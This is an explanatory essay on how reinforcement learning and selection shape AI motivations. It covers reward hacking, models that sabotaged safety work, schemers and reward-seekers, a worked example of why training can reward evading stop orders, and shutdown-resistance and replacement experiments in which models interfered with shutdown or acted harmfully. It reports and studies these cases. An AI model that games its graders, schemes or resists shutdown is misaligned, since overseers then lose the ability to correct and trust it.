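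These conversations made up 5 per cent of one model's reinforcement learning, and ordinary training data made up the rest. A comparison model used the same amount of computing on ordinary data alone. The researchers ran both models on 53 tests built independently of the conversations. The model with the trait training did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and its decline was significant on three.

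A stricter experiment used only conversations about health. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one of these, which measured cheating on impossible programming tasks, it scored 0.40 and the comparison model scored 0.14, with higher scores meaning less cheating.

The researchers trained another model on the original mixture of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Since the conversations were the same, the improvement must have come from what the researchers rewarded.

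The new habits also partly held up when a prompt told the models to give bad medical guidance. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. A prompt that encouraged careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply become less responsive to prompts in general.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models to give bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's score on a broader test of misalignment then fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that the difference may be an effect of long reinforcement learning in general.

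Some of the improvement comes from extra caution. The trait-trained model refused 24 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13 per cent, and 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, up from 1.5. Refusals can't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models answered. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products. The model may therefore behave best when a conversation looks like a test.

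These results support the hopeful conclusion of shard theory better than they support the theory itself. The researchers chose what to reward and got more of it. But if reward mainly strengthens circuits like the trash rule, a habit learned in conversations about health should depend on cues from those conversations, yet this one carried over to programming. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training strengthens broad traits of a persona, a character the model learned to imitate from text. Shards could be that broad, but the theory doesn't predict which ones will be.

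### Rewards that teach the wrong habit

Habits that spread widely are a problem when the reward is wrong. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and others (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models that had read about ways to exploit flaws in a scoring system. When the training tasks had such flaws, the models learned to exploit them. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work, apparently as a result of the same flawed scoring.

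Pope's remedy of penalizing bad behaviour works only on behaviour that developers notice. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes this objection when the optimist says that training seems to be working well. The pessimist replies that this is to be expected, because training has optimized the model to seem good to the people who judge it.

Suppose honest attempts at a programming task succeed 40 per cent of the time and earn a reward of 1 when they do. Cheating always passes the tests, so it earns 1 unless the grader catches it, in which case it earns 0. If the grader catches half of all cheats, cheating earns 0.5 on average and honest attempts earn 0.4, so training makes cheating more common. To reverse this, the grader would have to catch more than 60 per cent of cheats, or more than 90 per cent on a harder task where honest attempts succeed only 10 per cent of the time.

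A penalty of 1 for each detected cheat would lower that last figure to 45 per cent. But a kind of cheating that the grader never detects would still earn the full reward.

Rewards can also be wrong when nobody cheats. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, someone who wants reliable software may reward passing tests and so train a model to care about tests. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal had a similar weakness, although the flattery in that case was obvious within days.

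Developers can sometimes limit the damage without catching every cheat. Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that instructing a model to misbehave during training makes it less likely to misbehave later, when the instruction is absent. MacDiarmid and others used a similar method to reduce the wider misbehaviour in their own experiment. The models still learn to cheat, but the habit becomes tied to being asked to cheat.

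## The view that varied training turns routines into one general goal

An AI that cheats only when asked has a habit suited to one circumstance. Training on thousands of different tasks could give it thousands of such habits, or one motive that works on every task, such as wanting a high score. Some researchers expect the single motive to prevail if the tasks are varied enough.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) explain the reasoning behind this expectation in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They argue that a computation gains influence in training if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. They call such a computation a cognitive pattern, and one of their examples is Turner's circuit for grabbing trash. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's choices would change without it. A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours whatever actions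 the AI believes will lead to a particular result. They use the word "motivation" only to predict behaviour, and don't claim that a network has separate parts for beliefs and wants.

### Reading a motivation's fitness off a causal graph

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, for an AI that is learning to write software. It begins with the AI's actions, meaning the code it writes in one training attempt. The code passes some of the tests, and a reward model gives it a score. The reward is the number of tests passed plus that score. A high reward strengthens the cognitive patterns that produced the code, which gives them more influence over the AI once people are using it. That influence can have further effects long afterwards. The main line of the graph is therefore

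actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in use → long-run effects

A side branch leads from the tests to a copy of the reward in the log files. Nothing in training depends on this copy.

A motivation is fit to the extent that the actions it leads an AI to take increase that motivation's later influence. Suppose an AI's code earns one point for each of ten tests it passes, but one test is wrong, so correct code fails it. A reward model gives up to 5 more points for code that looks good. An AI that only wants the software to work passes nine tests and gets, say, 3 points for looks, for a total of 12. An AI that wants to pass every test and impress the reward model gets 15, so training favours its motivation even though it produces worse software.

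A motivation can be fit even if the thing it aims at has no effect on training. For example, an AI that wants a high number in the log files may find that passing the tests is its best option, and passing them also raises the real reward. If it learns to edit the log files directly, it can raise the number without raising the reward, and the motivation stops being fit. The human taste for sugar became much less useful in a similar way.

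### Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges

An AI could have different reasons for earning the full 15 points. A fitness-seeker wants to have influence when deployed, or wants something that leads closely to that influence, such as reward. Reward-seekers are the best-known example, but an AI could also want influence itself. Developers could distinguish reward-seekers from influence-seekers by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train the tendency away, while an influence-seeker would refuse in order to protect its position. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the usual reasons for expecting reward-seeking apply to all fitness-seekers, because their goals are all simple and none requires the AI to work out how good scores would serve some further purpose.

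A schemer seeks good scores as a means to a further goal. It might want as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. It would need power to achieve that, people using it to gain power, and good scores now so that people use it. Almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to score well, so there are far more possible schemers than fitness-seekers. But a schemer may lose influence by taking risks. For example, it might mistake a test for a real opportunity to seize power, and the developers would then retrain it or stop using it.

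A kludge is a patchwork of narrow motivations that together score well in training. In the software example, these could be separate desires to pass correct tests, pass incorrect tests and impress the reward model. Some motivations may matter only in certain situations. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model that Anthropic researchers found was interested in exploiting flawed scoring when it wrote code, but not when it chatted.

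A set of animal-like routines would be a kludge, a patchwork in which each piece needs to correlate with reward only in its own narrow range of situations. A piece therefore doesn't have to involve a goal at all. Mallen and Shlegeris allow for rote behaviour and for rules about the action itself, such as closing every bracket that the code opens. The goose's neck pull and the squirrel's hoarding would be pieces of this sort. Turner's shards also form a patchwork. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares largely about which pieces it will contain and how well developers can choose them, whereas the argument from varied training casts doubt on whether training will produce a patchwork at all.

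The three kinds of AI would behave differently once people were using them. A schemer would try to gain power. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever seemed likely to earn reward or keep it in use. That would make it easier to control than a schemer, but not safe. A kludge might carry on as it did in training, or its pieces might combine dangerously, depending on what they were.

Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a "wireheader", an AI that wants the internal activity that training has tied to success, somewhat as people want to feel happy. It would usually act like a fitness-seeker, but it would have a reason to look for a picture that made its trash detector as active as possible. Turner expects a robot with an ordinary trash shard to reject that plan.

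### Why a patchwork would lose ground

Suppose an AI has learned to pass tests and to please a reward model, and its developers add a negotiation task in which its reward is the money it makes. None of its existing motivations applies. But if it sometimes reasons about what the grader will reward, it can work out that money counts. Attempts that include this reasoning score better, so training strengthens it. Training may also start to build a separate motivation to make money in negotiations, but that motivation won't help on the next new task. Reasoning about the grader will, so training will strengthen it further.

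Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn from text. Each passage trains the network both to reproduce it and to use general patterns that would have predicted it. The general patterns also help with other passages, so training strengthens them far more often.

The argument works only if the AI already knows which actions would score well. A goose has no concept of descendants, so no amount of variety could make her want them. A language model has learned about graders from text, but it must also act on that knowledge at least occasionally for training to reinforce a goal based on it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* emphasizes that the reward function evaluates only the motivations that training explores.

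### What favours the patchwork

Mallen and Shlegeris don't assume that the fittest motivation wins, partly because routines are fast. An AI that responds to a failing test by fixing the code starts work sooner than one that first considers how the test affects its reward. A schemer has even more to consider before it starts.

An AI could use fast routines most of the time and keep a general goal for deciding when to override them, so the need for speed is a weaker objection to such a goal than it seems. People drive a familiar route by habit but still choose where to go. Such an AI would appear to have only routines until one of them stopped serving the goal and the AI overrode it.

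Training may also use few kinds of reward, even if it includes many tasks. A single motivation, wanting to pass tests, can be enough for a thousand programming tasks that all award points for passing tests. If developers use only a handful of scoring methods, a model with one motivation for each could earn nearly the maximum reward, and a general goal would add little.

Pretraining, the stage in which the network learned to predict text, also influences the result. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the result to Bayesian inference, in which the final odds depend on the starting odds as well as the evidence. If pretraining makes a set of helpful habits 100 times as likely as reward-seeking, and reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking by a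 factor of 10, the habits are still ten times as likely. More reinforcement learning would reduce this advantage.

The order of events can also matter. If graders catch an AI cheating a few times early on, it may stop cheating and never find a subtler method that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris think this dependence on history is plausible. They also think their method would be of little use if the dependence were strong, because a graph of a single attempt leaves out the history.

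Selection depends on more than reward. Developers also test an AI before they release it and change the training if they dislike what they find. They could expose a reward-seeker by offering it reward for harmful behaviour, so a pure reward-seeker is no longer the fittest kind of AI once developers run such tests. Ideally the tests favour the motivation the developers intended, but they could also favour a schemer that is good at passing them.

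### A toy model of the competition

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument about variety into equations. Suppose each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't. Let p be the share of attempts that do, s the average reward those attempts earn, and ℓ the average reward the others earn. The average reward in one training environment is then

R = p · s + (1 − p) · ℓ

Here s measures the AI's skill when it reasons about reward, and ℓ measures its local skill, the tricks and habits that work in this environment. Three underlying numbers z, x and y control p, s and ℓ, through the same S-shaped curve that set the probability of turning left in the maze. If training moves each number in proportion to its effect on R, and all three learn equally easily, then

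dz/dt = p(1 − p)(s − ℓ)

dx/dt = p · s(1 − s)

dy/dt = (1 − p) · ℓ(1 − ℓ)

The right-hand side of the equation for z has the same form as the covariance that predicted whether flattery would spread. Reasoning about reward becomes more common when it earns more reward than the alternative. Under the other equations, each skill improves only through attempts that use it.

Suppose the AI reasons about reward in 1 per cent of attempts, which earn 0.8 on average, while the rest earn 0.5. With one environment, the rate of change is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.003 for z and 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.25 for y. The local skill improves so much faster that by the time it also earns 0.8, and reasoning about reward no longer offers an advantage, the share of attempts that use such reasoning has grown only from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent.

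Now suppose there are 200 such environments. Local skills don't transfer between them, but both reasoning about reward and skill at it transfer perfectly. Each local skill still starts improving at a rate of 0.25. The rate for z is 200 times what it was, about 0.6, because every environment contributes to it. Reasoning about reward now takes over more than half of all attempts when the local skills have reached only about 0.6. They then improve even more slowly, because few attempts use them.

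If the AI had reasoned about reward in only 0.1 per cent of attempts at first, 200 environments would not have been enough. Under the toy scaling law, as long as the starting share p is small, the outcome depends on p multiplied by the number of environments, so a starting share ten times lower requires about ten times as many environments. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, plotting the starting share against the number of environments needed gives a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales.

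This result depends on the assumption that local skills don't transfer. Suppose each environment passes on 10 per cent of its improvement in local skill to every other one. With 200 environments, local skills then improve 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9 times as fast as before, and they easily beat reasoning about reward. Adding more environments wouldn't change this, because reasoning about reward could never gain more than a tenfold advantage from transfer. It would have the same advantage with only ten environments and no transfer of local skills, and ten environments are too few in this example.

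The example also assumes that reasoning about reward helps from the start, but *Physics of RL* shows that it can win without an initial advantage if the AI gets better at it quickly enough. Its equations, though, treat the two skills as unrelated, which the post acknowledges is probably unrealistic. An AI that has learned to program will program better whether or not it is thinking about its grader. If local skill carried over like this, reasoning about reward would keep up more easily. However, a reader of the post objected that training may not preserve such reasoning if it only relies on local skill and takes extra effort.

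### From the toy model to real training

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since developed a way to measure these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. The team tested it on several training pipelines and models. It improves on the toy model, whose numbers are assumptions, and on causal graphs, which show the direction of selection but not its size.

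In the toy example, an AI trained in 200 environments also makes 200 times as many attempts, so variety and the amount of training rise together. But the equations suggest that variety would matter even if total computing stayed the same. Each added environment would then leave fewer attempts for the others, so each local skill would improve more slowly, while a general strategy could still improve with every attempt.

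There is some evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3 sided increasingly with its grader during reinforcement learning, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) couldn't reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3. Both studies compared earlier and later versions of a model. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would have to train copies of one model on few environments and on many, with the same amount of computing. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar experiment, which would first make reasoning about reward more common, then test whether it needs less of a head start when training is more varied.

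Even a clear result that training favours general strategies wouldn't show which one it favours, because the equations would be the same if p stood for any other way of thinking that helps in many environments. The reader who raised the problem of extra effort also gave the example of arithmetic, which transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Honesty may be another example, since Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training on health conversations also reduced cheating on programming tasks. But wherever the scoring is flawed, an honest AI gets less reward than a reward-seeking one.

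## The view that animals are the wrong comparison

Selection continues after a training run ends, because companies copy the AIs that succeed and drop the ones that fail. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this competition will favour selfish AIs, as natural selection has favoured selfish animals. His critics answer that AI development has little in common with life in the wild, and some think that people who see animal-like drives in today's AIs are reading too much into a few striking stories.

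### Natural selection among AIs

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The conditions don't require DNA, and AIs seem to meet them. AIs differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers adopt some versions more than others.

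Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an individual's own kind, often at the expense of others, whether or not the motive is selfish. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread, although lions know nothing about genes. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. Competition also pushes companies to hand more decisions to their AIs and check them less. A developer who builds a considerate AI doesn't solve the problem if less considerate ones outcompete it.

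Hendrycks supports the argument with the Price equation, a general description of how selection changes a trait. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for an individual with the trait and 0 for one without it, z̄ is the share of individuals with the trait, w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half the dogs in a population are aggressive, and that aggressive dogs leave three pups each while calm dogs leave one. The covariance is 0.25 × (3 − 1) = 0.5 and the average is 2, so the aggressive share rises by 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, from 50 to 75 per cent. If a breeder lets the calm dogs have three pups each and the aggressive ones only one, the share falls to 25 per cent. The equation holds in both cases, so nobody can use it to predict which traits will spread without knowing what determines w.

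### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this gap. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too, and it has made many breeds meek and obedient. People often kill a dog that attacks them, or at least stop it from breeding. Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives.

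Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. AIs qualify completely, or at least did when Boudry and Friederich were writing, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly altered copies of itself. New AI variants also arise differently than in ordinary evolution, because developers borrow ideas from rivals, replace whole designs at once, and have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

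A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares has made a similar case on an AI forum. Developers choose the text and tasks that shape a model, much as breeders choose the conditions in which their animals must do well. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face strongly raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. The critic expects gradient descent to work even better than breeding, for reasons much like Pope's: it changes the weights directly, and a language model can learn what its developers want from it.

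The critic admits that this wouldn't make a superintelligent dog safe. It might replace humans with owners it liked better, who never tired of playing with it. A drive for affection could go wrong in the same way as the taste for sugar. The hormone evidence shows that breeding changed dogs' temperament, but not what dogs would do if they could redesign their owners.

Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that some people breed dogs to be vicious, and that an army could select AIs for how well they kill. Such AIs would count as domesticated because people would decide which ones to keep.

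### When selection would become blind

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs went feral, as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own. For that to happen, AIs would have to copy themselves without human supervision, and the copies would have to vary and compete for something scarce, such as computing time or money, over many generations. This process could start by accident or deliberately. Boudry and Friederich borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army breeding the ultimate soldier in a walled park, where millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes them.

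Humans could lose control without selection becoming blind. An AI that redesigned itself could decide which of its traits to keep, probably with more foresight than any human breeder. The result might be catastrophic, but natural selection wouldn't have caused it. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about an AI that hides selfish aims to pass its developers' tests. It must have the aims before it can hide them, so the tests don't explain where they came from. For natural selection to explain them, each generation of AIs would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the developers ever noticing and selecting against it.

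This answers Hendrycks's claim about natural selection better than it answers his worry about competition. Boudry and Friederich note that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. But passengers hear about crashes, and regulators know the main ways a reactor can fail. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses and that its developers understand it less well. They are right that neither difference makes selection blind. But people who can see what they are choosing may still choose badly if they judge by appearances, as users did when they pressed thumbs-up for GPT-4o's flattery. Hendrycks lists merely seeming useful among the traits that could help an AI spread.

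### What breeders fail to notice

Breeders have often produced things they didn't want. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. They use the example to show that people bred plants for thousands of years without understanding inheritance. The example also shows that breeders can control which plants reproduce without controlling the result.

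The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued this point in an exchange with Boudry. They had earlier distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control the reproduction of AIs, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment selects among them. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even the breeder scenario can go wrong, because developers can judge a very complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

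In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders worked the same way, choosing animals by how they looked and behaved, and he grants that this carries some risk. The comparison probably understates that risk, because a breeder who overlooks a fault has one bad litter, while a developer who overlooks one may release it to millions of users at once. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. Testers would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it in ten thousand conversations, but it would happen about a hundred times in a hundred million real ones.

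Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AIs copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. These experiments meet the first condition for going feral, but they don't show copies varying and competing over many generations. Müller and colleagues say the copying isn't yet a consequence of evolution. It is unclear how much of this would have to happen before a system should count as feral. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone defines measurable thresholds. The two sides are closer on policy than on theory, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

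### Selection for tasks instead of survival

Boudry and Friederich still compare AIs to animals, though to tame ones. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, also likes the comparison with domestic animals, but he doubts that AIs must have anything like an animal's drives.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, begins by arguing that evolution and AI development select different things. Evolution keeps or discards whole organisms. Every living animal's ancestors survived long enough to reproduce, so all animal abilities developed in creatures that had to keep themselves alive. AI developers select weights, designs, training methods and data according to how well the resulting system performs its tasks. The system doesn't have to survive for its successors to benefit from it. Even a useless intermediate version of a network helps, because its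 errors determine the next step of gradient descent, whereas an animal that dies before breeding passes nothing on.

Drexler concludes that training produces "responsive agency" by default. The system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task, and it can reason about survival without being organized around it. It is often hard to say what would be trying to survive, because one application may use dozens of models that each run briefly and stop. Drexler thinks people could carry out even enormous projects this way, with some AIs drafting plans, humans choosing among them, and other AIs doing limited pieces of the work or checking the results.

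This also gives him an answer to Omohundro, whose chess-playing AI avoids being switched off. The reasoning applies only to an AI that acts on a lasting goal, and Drexler says people often forget this condition and apply the conclusion to anything intelligent. Boudry adds that a language model does nothing until someone asks it something. That is a fair description of a chatbot, but an agent started on a long task keeps acting without further prompts.

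Drexler lists several ways organism-like drives could arise in AI, including reinforcement learning in an environment, economic pressure and imitation. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to live and often wanted power, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context suggests them. (Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers offered a similar explanation for models that acted to preserve other models.) Drexler expects such patterns to depend on context and to be easier to change than an animal's drives.

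Drexler's exceptions cover a good deal of modern training, however. Suppose an agent is rewarded for finishing tasks and finishes 80 per cent of them when nothing interrupts it, but an order to stop arrives in one attempt out of ten. An agent that always obeys will finish only 72 per cent, because it loses the interrupted attempts, while one that evades the order and carries on will finish 80 per cent. Training will therefore favour evasion unless the developers penalize it, even though the reward doesn't include survival. If the orders never appear in training, there is no such pressure in either direction. Drexler has shown that AIs lack the reason every animal has for a survival drive, but a particular training environment may supply another.

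His own main worry is AIs that succeed at pleasing people. He compares them to social media feeds, which hold users' attention so well that they can become addictive. Humans would then be the ones responding to a supernormal stimulus, like the bird with the giant egg.

### Talking apes and scheming AIs

Experiments are needed to find out whether today's models have drives of their own. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think many such experiments repeat the mistakes of an earlier search for human traits in other minds (*Lessons from a Chimp*, 2025). Their paper is about research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want it to have.

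In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in a young chimpanzee called Washoe, raised her much like a child and taught her 132 signs from American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words into new meanings. But researchers in this field recorded the most impressive things their apes did without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

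The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, and recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had unknowingly prompted him. One 16-sign "sentence" consisted entirely of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace suggested that Nim had learned that a flurry of signs for things he liked brought them sooner, which is simpler than learning grammar. Funding for the research collapsed after he published.

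Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. In a famous story, GPT-4 hires a worker online and pretends to be blind so that the worker will solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model. In another study, the definition of cheating at chess included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that study's claim that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of its games.

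Summerfield and colleagues also object to experiments whose results seem alarming mainly because of the story around them. Nobody would be alarmed if a model told to recommend one dessert wavered after learning that another was better. A model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down faces formally the same conflict, yet researchers cite it as evidence of a threat to humanity. Summerfield and colleagues compare the models to actors, whose willingness to shoot people on stage is little evidence of what they will do at home.

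A model that is only playing a ruthless assistant could still do harm, though, because it may have access to real accounts. Terrace's discovery also shows that Nim did have a strong tendency, though not the one people had hoped for. Nim had learned a way of getting food, not grammar. Summerfield and colleagues want better controls because they take the danger from scheming seriously. One of the best-controlled cases so far concerns shutdown.

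### Why models resist being shut down

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could continue. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow a shutdown. Many people took this as a sign of a survival instinct.

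In July 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model and varied the instructions. The team ran each version 1,000 times and measured how often the model immediately let the shutdown happen.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Model told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
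| Model told that allowing a shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after the task is done | 100% |

The first figure overstates how much the model resisted shutdown, because the team counted any other action as a failure, including an attempt to hand in its answers early. The model's written reasoning also showed confusion. In 89 per cent of the cases where it had been told to allow a shutdown and didn't comply, its reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

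The last two versions are the most informative. A model with a strong survival drive should have resisted most when it faced being wiped, and kept resisting after it finished the maths. Instead, resistance disappeared once it no longer served the task. Omohundro's chess player would behave like this, unlike the goose, which keeps pulling after the egg has gone.

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate was probably below 0.3 per cent, but only for that wording. Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well when the DeepMind team tried them. Palisade found that some models still resisted shutdown when told to put it first. In February 2026 it demonstrated the behaviour on a robot, and reported that explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. Part of the disagreement is therefore due to differences in the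 wording and in the models the researchers tested.

The two groups agree on more than their headlines suggest. Palisade's researchers say that they never claimed to have found a survival drive, and that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour. The DeepMind team doesn't rule out a mild preference for staying on, which this test is too noisy to detect.

Another experiment is harder to explain by conflicting instructions. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company that was about to replace them, and most still acted harmfully when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would share their aims. Anthropic's researchers couldn't say how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario put the model under heavy pressure and removed the harmless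 options.

The deeper dispute is over whether it matters that the AI resists shutdown in order to complete a task. One of the DeepMind researchers is much less worried by an AI that takes its goals from its instructions, because the people who write the instructions can add a rule that shutdown always comes first. A critic replied that almost any long task gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. The AI could work this out again each time, with no lasting wish to survive, and a rule about shutdown wouldn't stop it from finding other unwanted ways to protect its task.

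Whether a robot is protecting itself or its work makes little difference to someone trying to stop it at that moment, but it does affect what they should have done beforehand. If the robot is only protecting its work, clear instructions may be enough, as long as whoever wrote them thought of everything that might need to take priority over the job.

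## How rigid the routines of animals and trained agents are

A rule that puts shutdown first works only if the agent can interrupt what it is doing. People who write about minds and machines often tell stories about animals that can't interrupt a routine, but they call behaviour rigid for three different reasons, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. An animal may make a fixed movement, as a goose does when it draws its neck back with no egg under its bill. It may respond to a fixed cue even when the cue is misleading, while adapting its movements to the situation. Or it may have a fixed aim, which it pursues by whatever means work, long after the aim has stopped doing it any good.

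### The wasp at her burrow

The most famous example of a rigid animal routine comes from the digger wasp Sphex. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version of the story, the female paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times in a row, and compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines in a computer's memory.

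Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, coined the word "sphexish", after the Sphex wasp, for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the wasp's story for thirty years, partly to express the fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously. Keijzer (2013) traced the story to its origin in *The Sphex story* and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start.

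Wooldridge's version closely follows a passage in *The Science of Life*, a popular book from 1931 by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph then describes an American Sphex that dragged her prey straight in after a few trials, but Wooldridge left this out.

The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. He moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and the other wasps he tested in that colony were just as persistent. In a second colony some distance away, the first wasp he tested dragged the cricket in after two or three trials, and her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in another place, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre decided that the wasps that stopped repeating it were exceptions. Keijzer points out that Fabre gave no reason for this, although it suited his view that God had created each species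 along with its behaviour.

The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on a Sphex that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day, she skipped the visit to her burrow and pulled the grasshopper straight in on the fifth trial. On the second day she did so after they had moved it four times, and on the last day after seven. The result is poor evidence of learning, because it comes from one wasp and she didn't get quicker with practice, but it is enough to disprove the claim that Sphex can never break the routine.

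Later researchers found large differences between species. In the 1930s Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, got one species of Ammophila, a digger wasp that hunts caterpillars, to repeat the visit up to twenty times. Walter Teschner confirmed that maximum in 1959, but a second species repeated the visit no more than three or four times. He also noticed that some wasps enter the burrow head first and use the visit to turn round, so they can come out facing the prey. Such a wasp can't skip the visit unless she finds another way to turn. Fabre's wasps may have had the same difficulty.

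Jane Brockmann ran a more systematic test, published in 1985, on 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species. She moved each wasp's prey to up to fifteen positions, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, and ten stopped repeating it and drew the prey in. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

A long run of repetitions is weak evidence that a wasp can't break the loop. Of the 22 wasps that either broke it or completed all fifteen trials, 12 completed them. If every wasp had the same chance of breaking the loop on each trial, that chance would be about 4 per cent, since 0.96^15 is about 0.54. Such a wasp would still have about a one in five chance of repeating the visit forty times, since 0.96^40 is about 0.2. Wasps surely differ more than this assumes, but Fabre's record doesn't show that his wasp was unable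 to do anything else.

Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. But NC State University's teaching page on sand wasps, *Case Study*, still gives the older account, citing Fabre's experiment and calling the wasp's behaviour "highly rigid and stereotypic".

### What an inspection changes

Digger wasps can be much more flexible about when to feed their young than about how to bring food in. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) studied *Ammophila pubescens* on two heaths in the south of England. A female lays an egg on a caterpillar in a burrow, seals the burrow, and returns two or three days later to inspect it. If the larva is healthy, she brings more caterpillars. If the egg hasn't hatched, she waits, and if she finds parasites,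 she abandons the nest. She may look after as many as nine nests at once.

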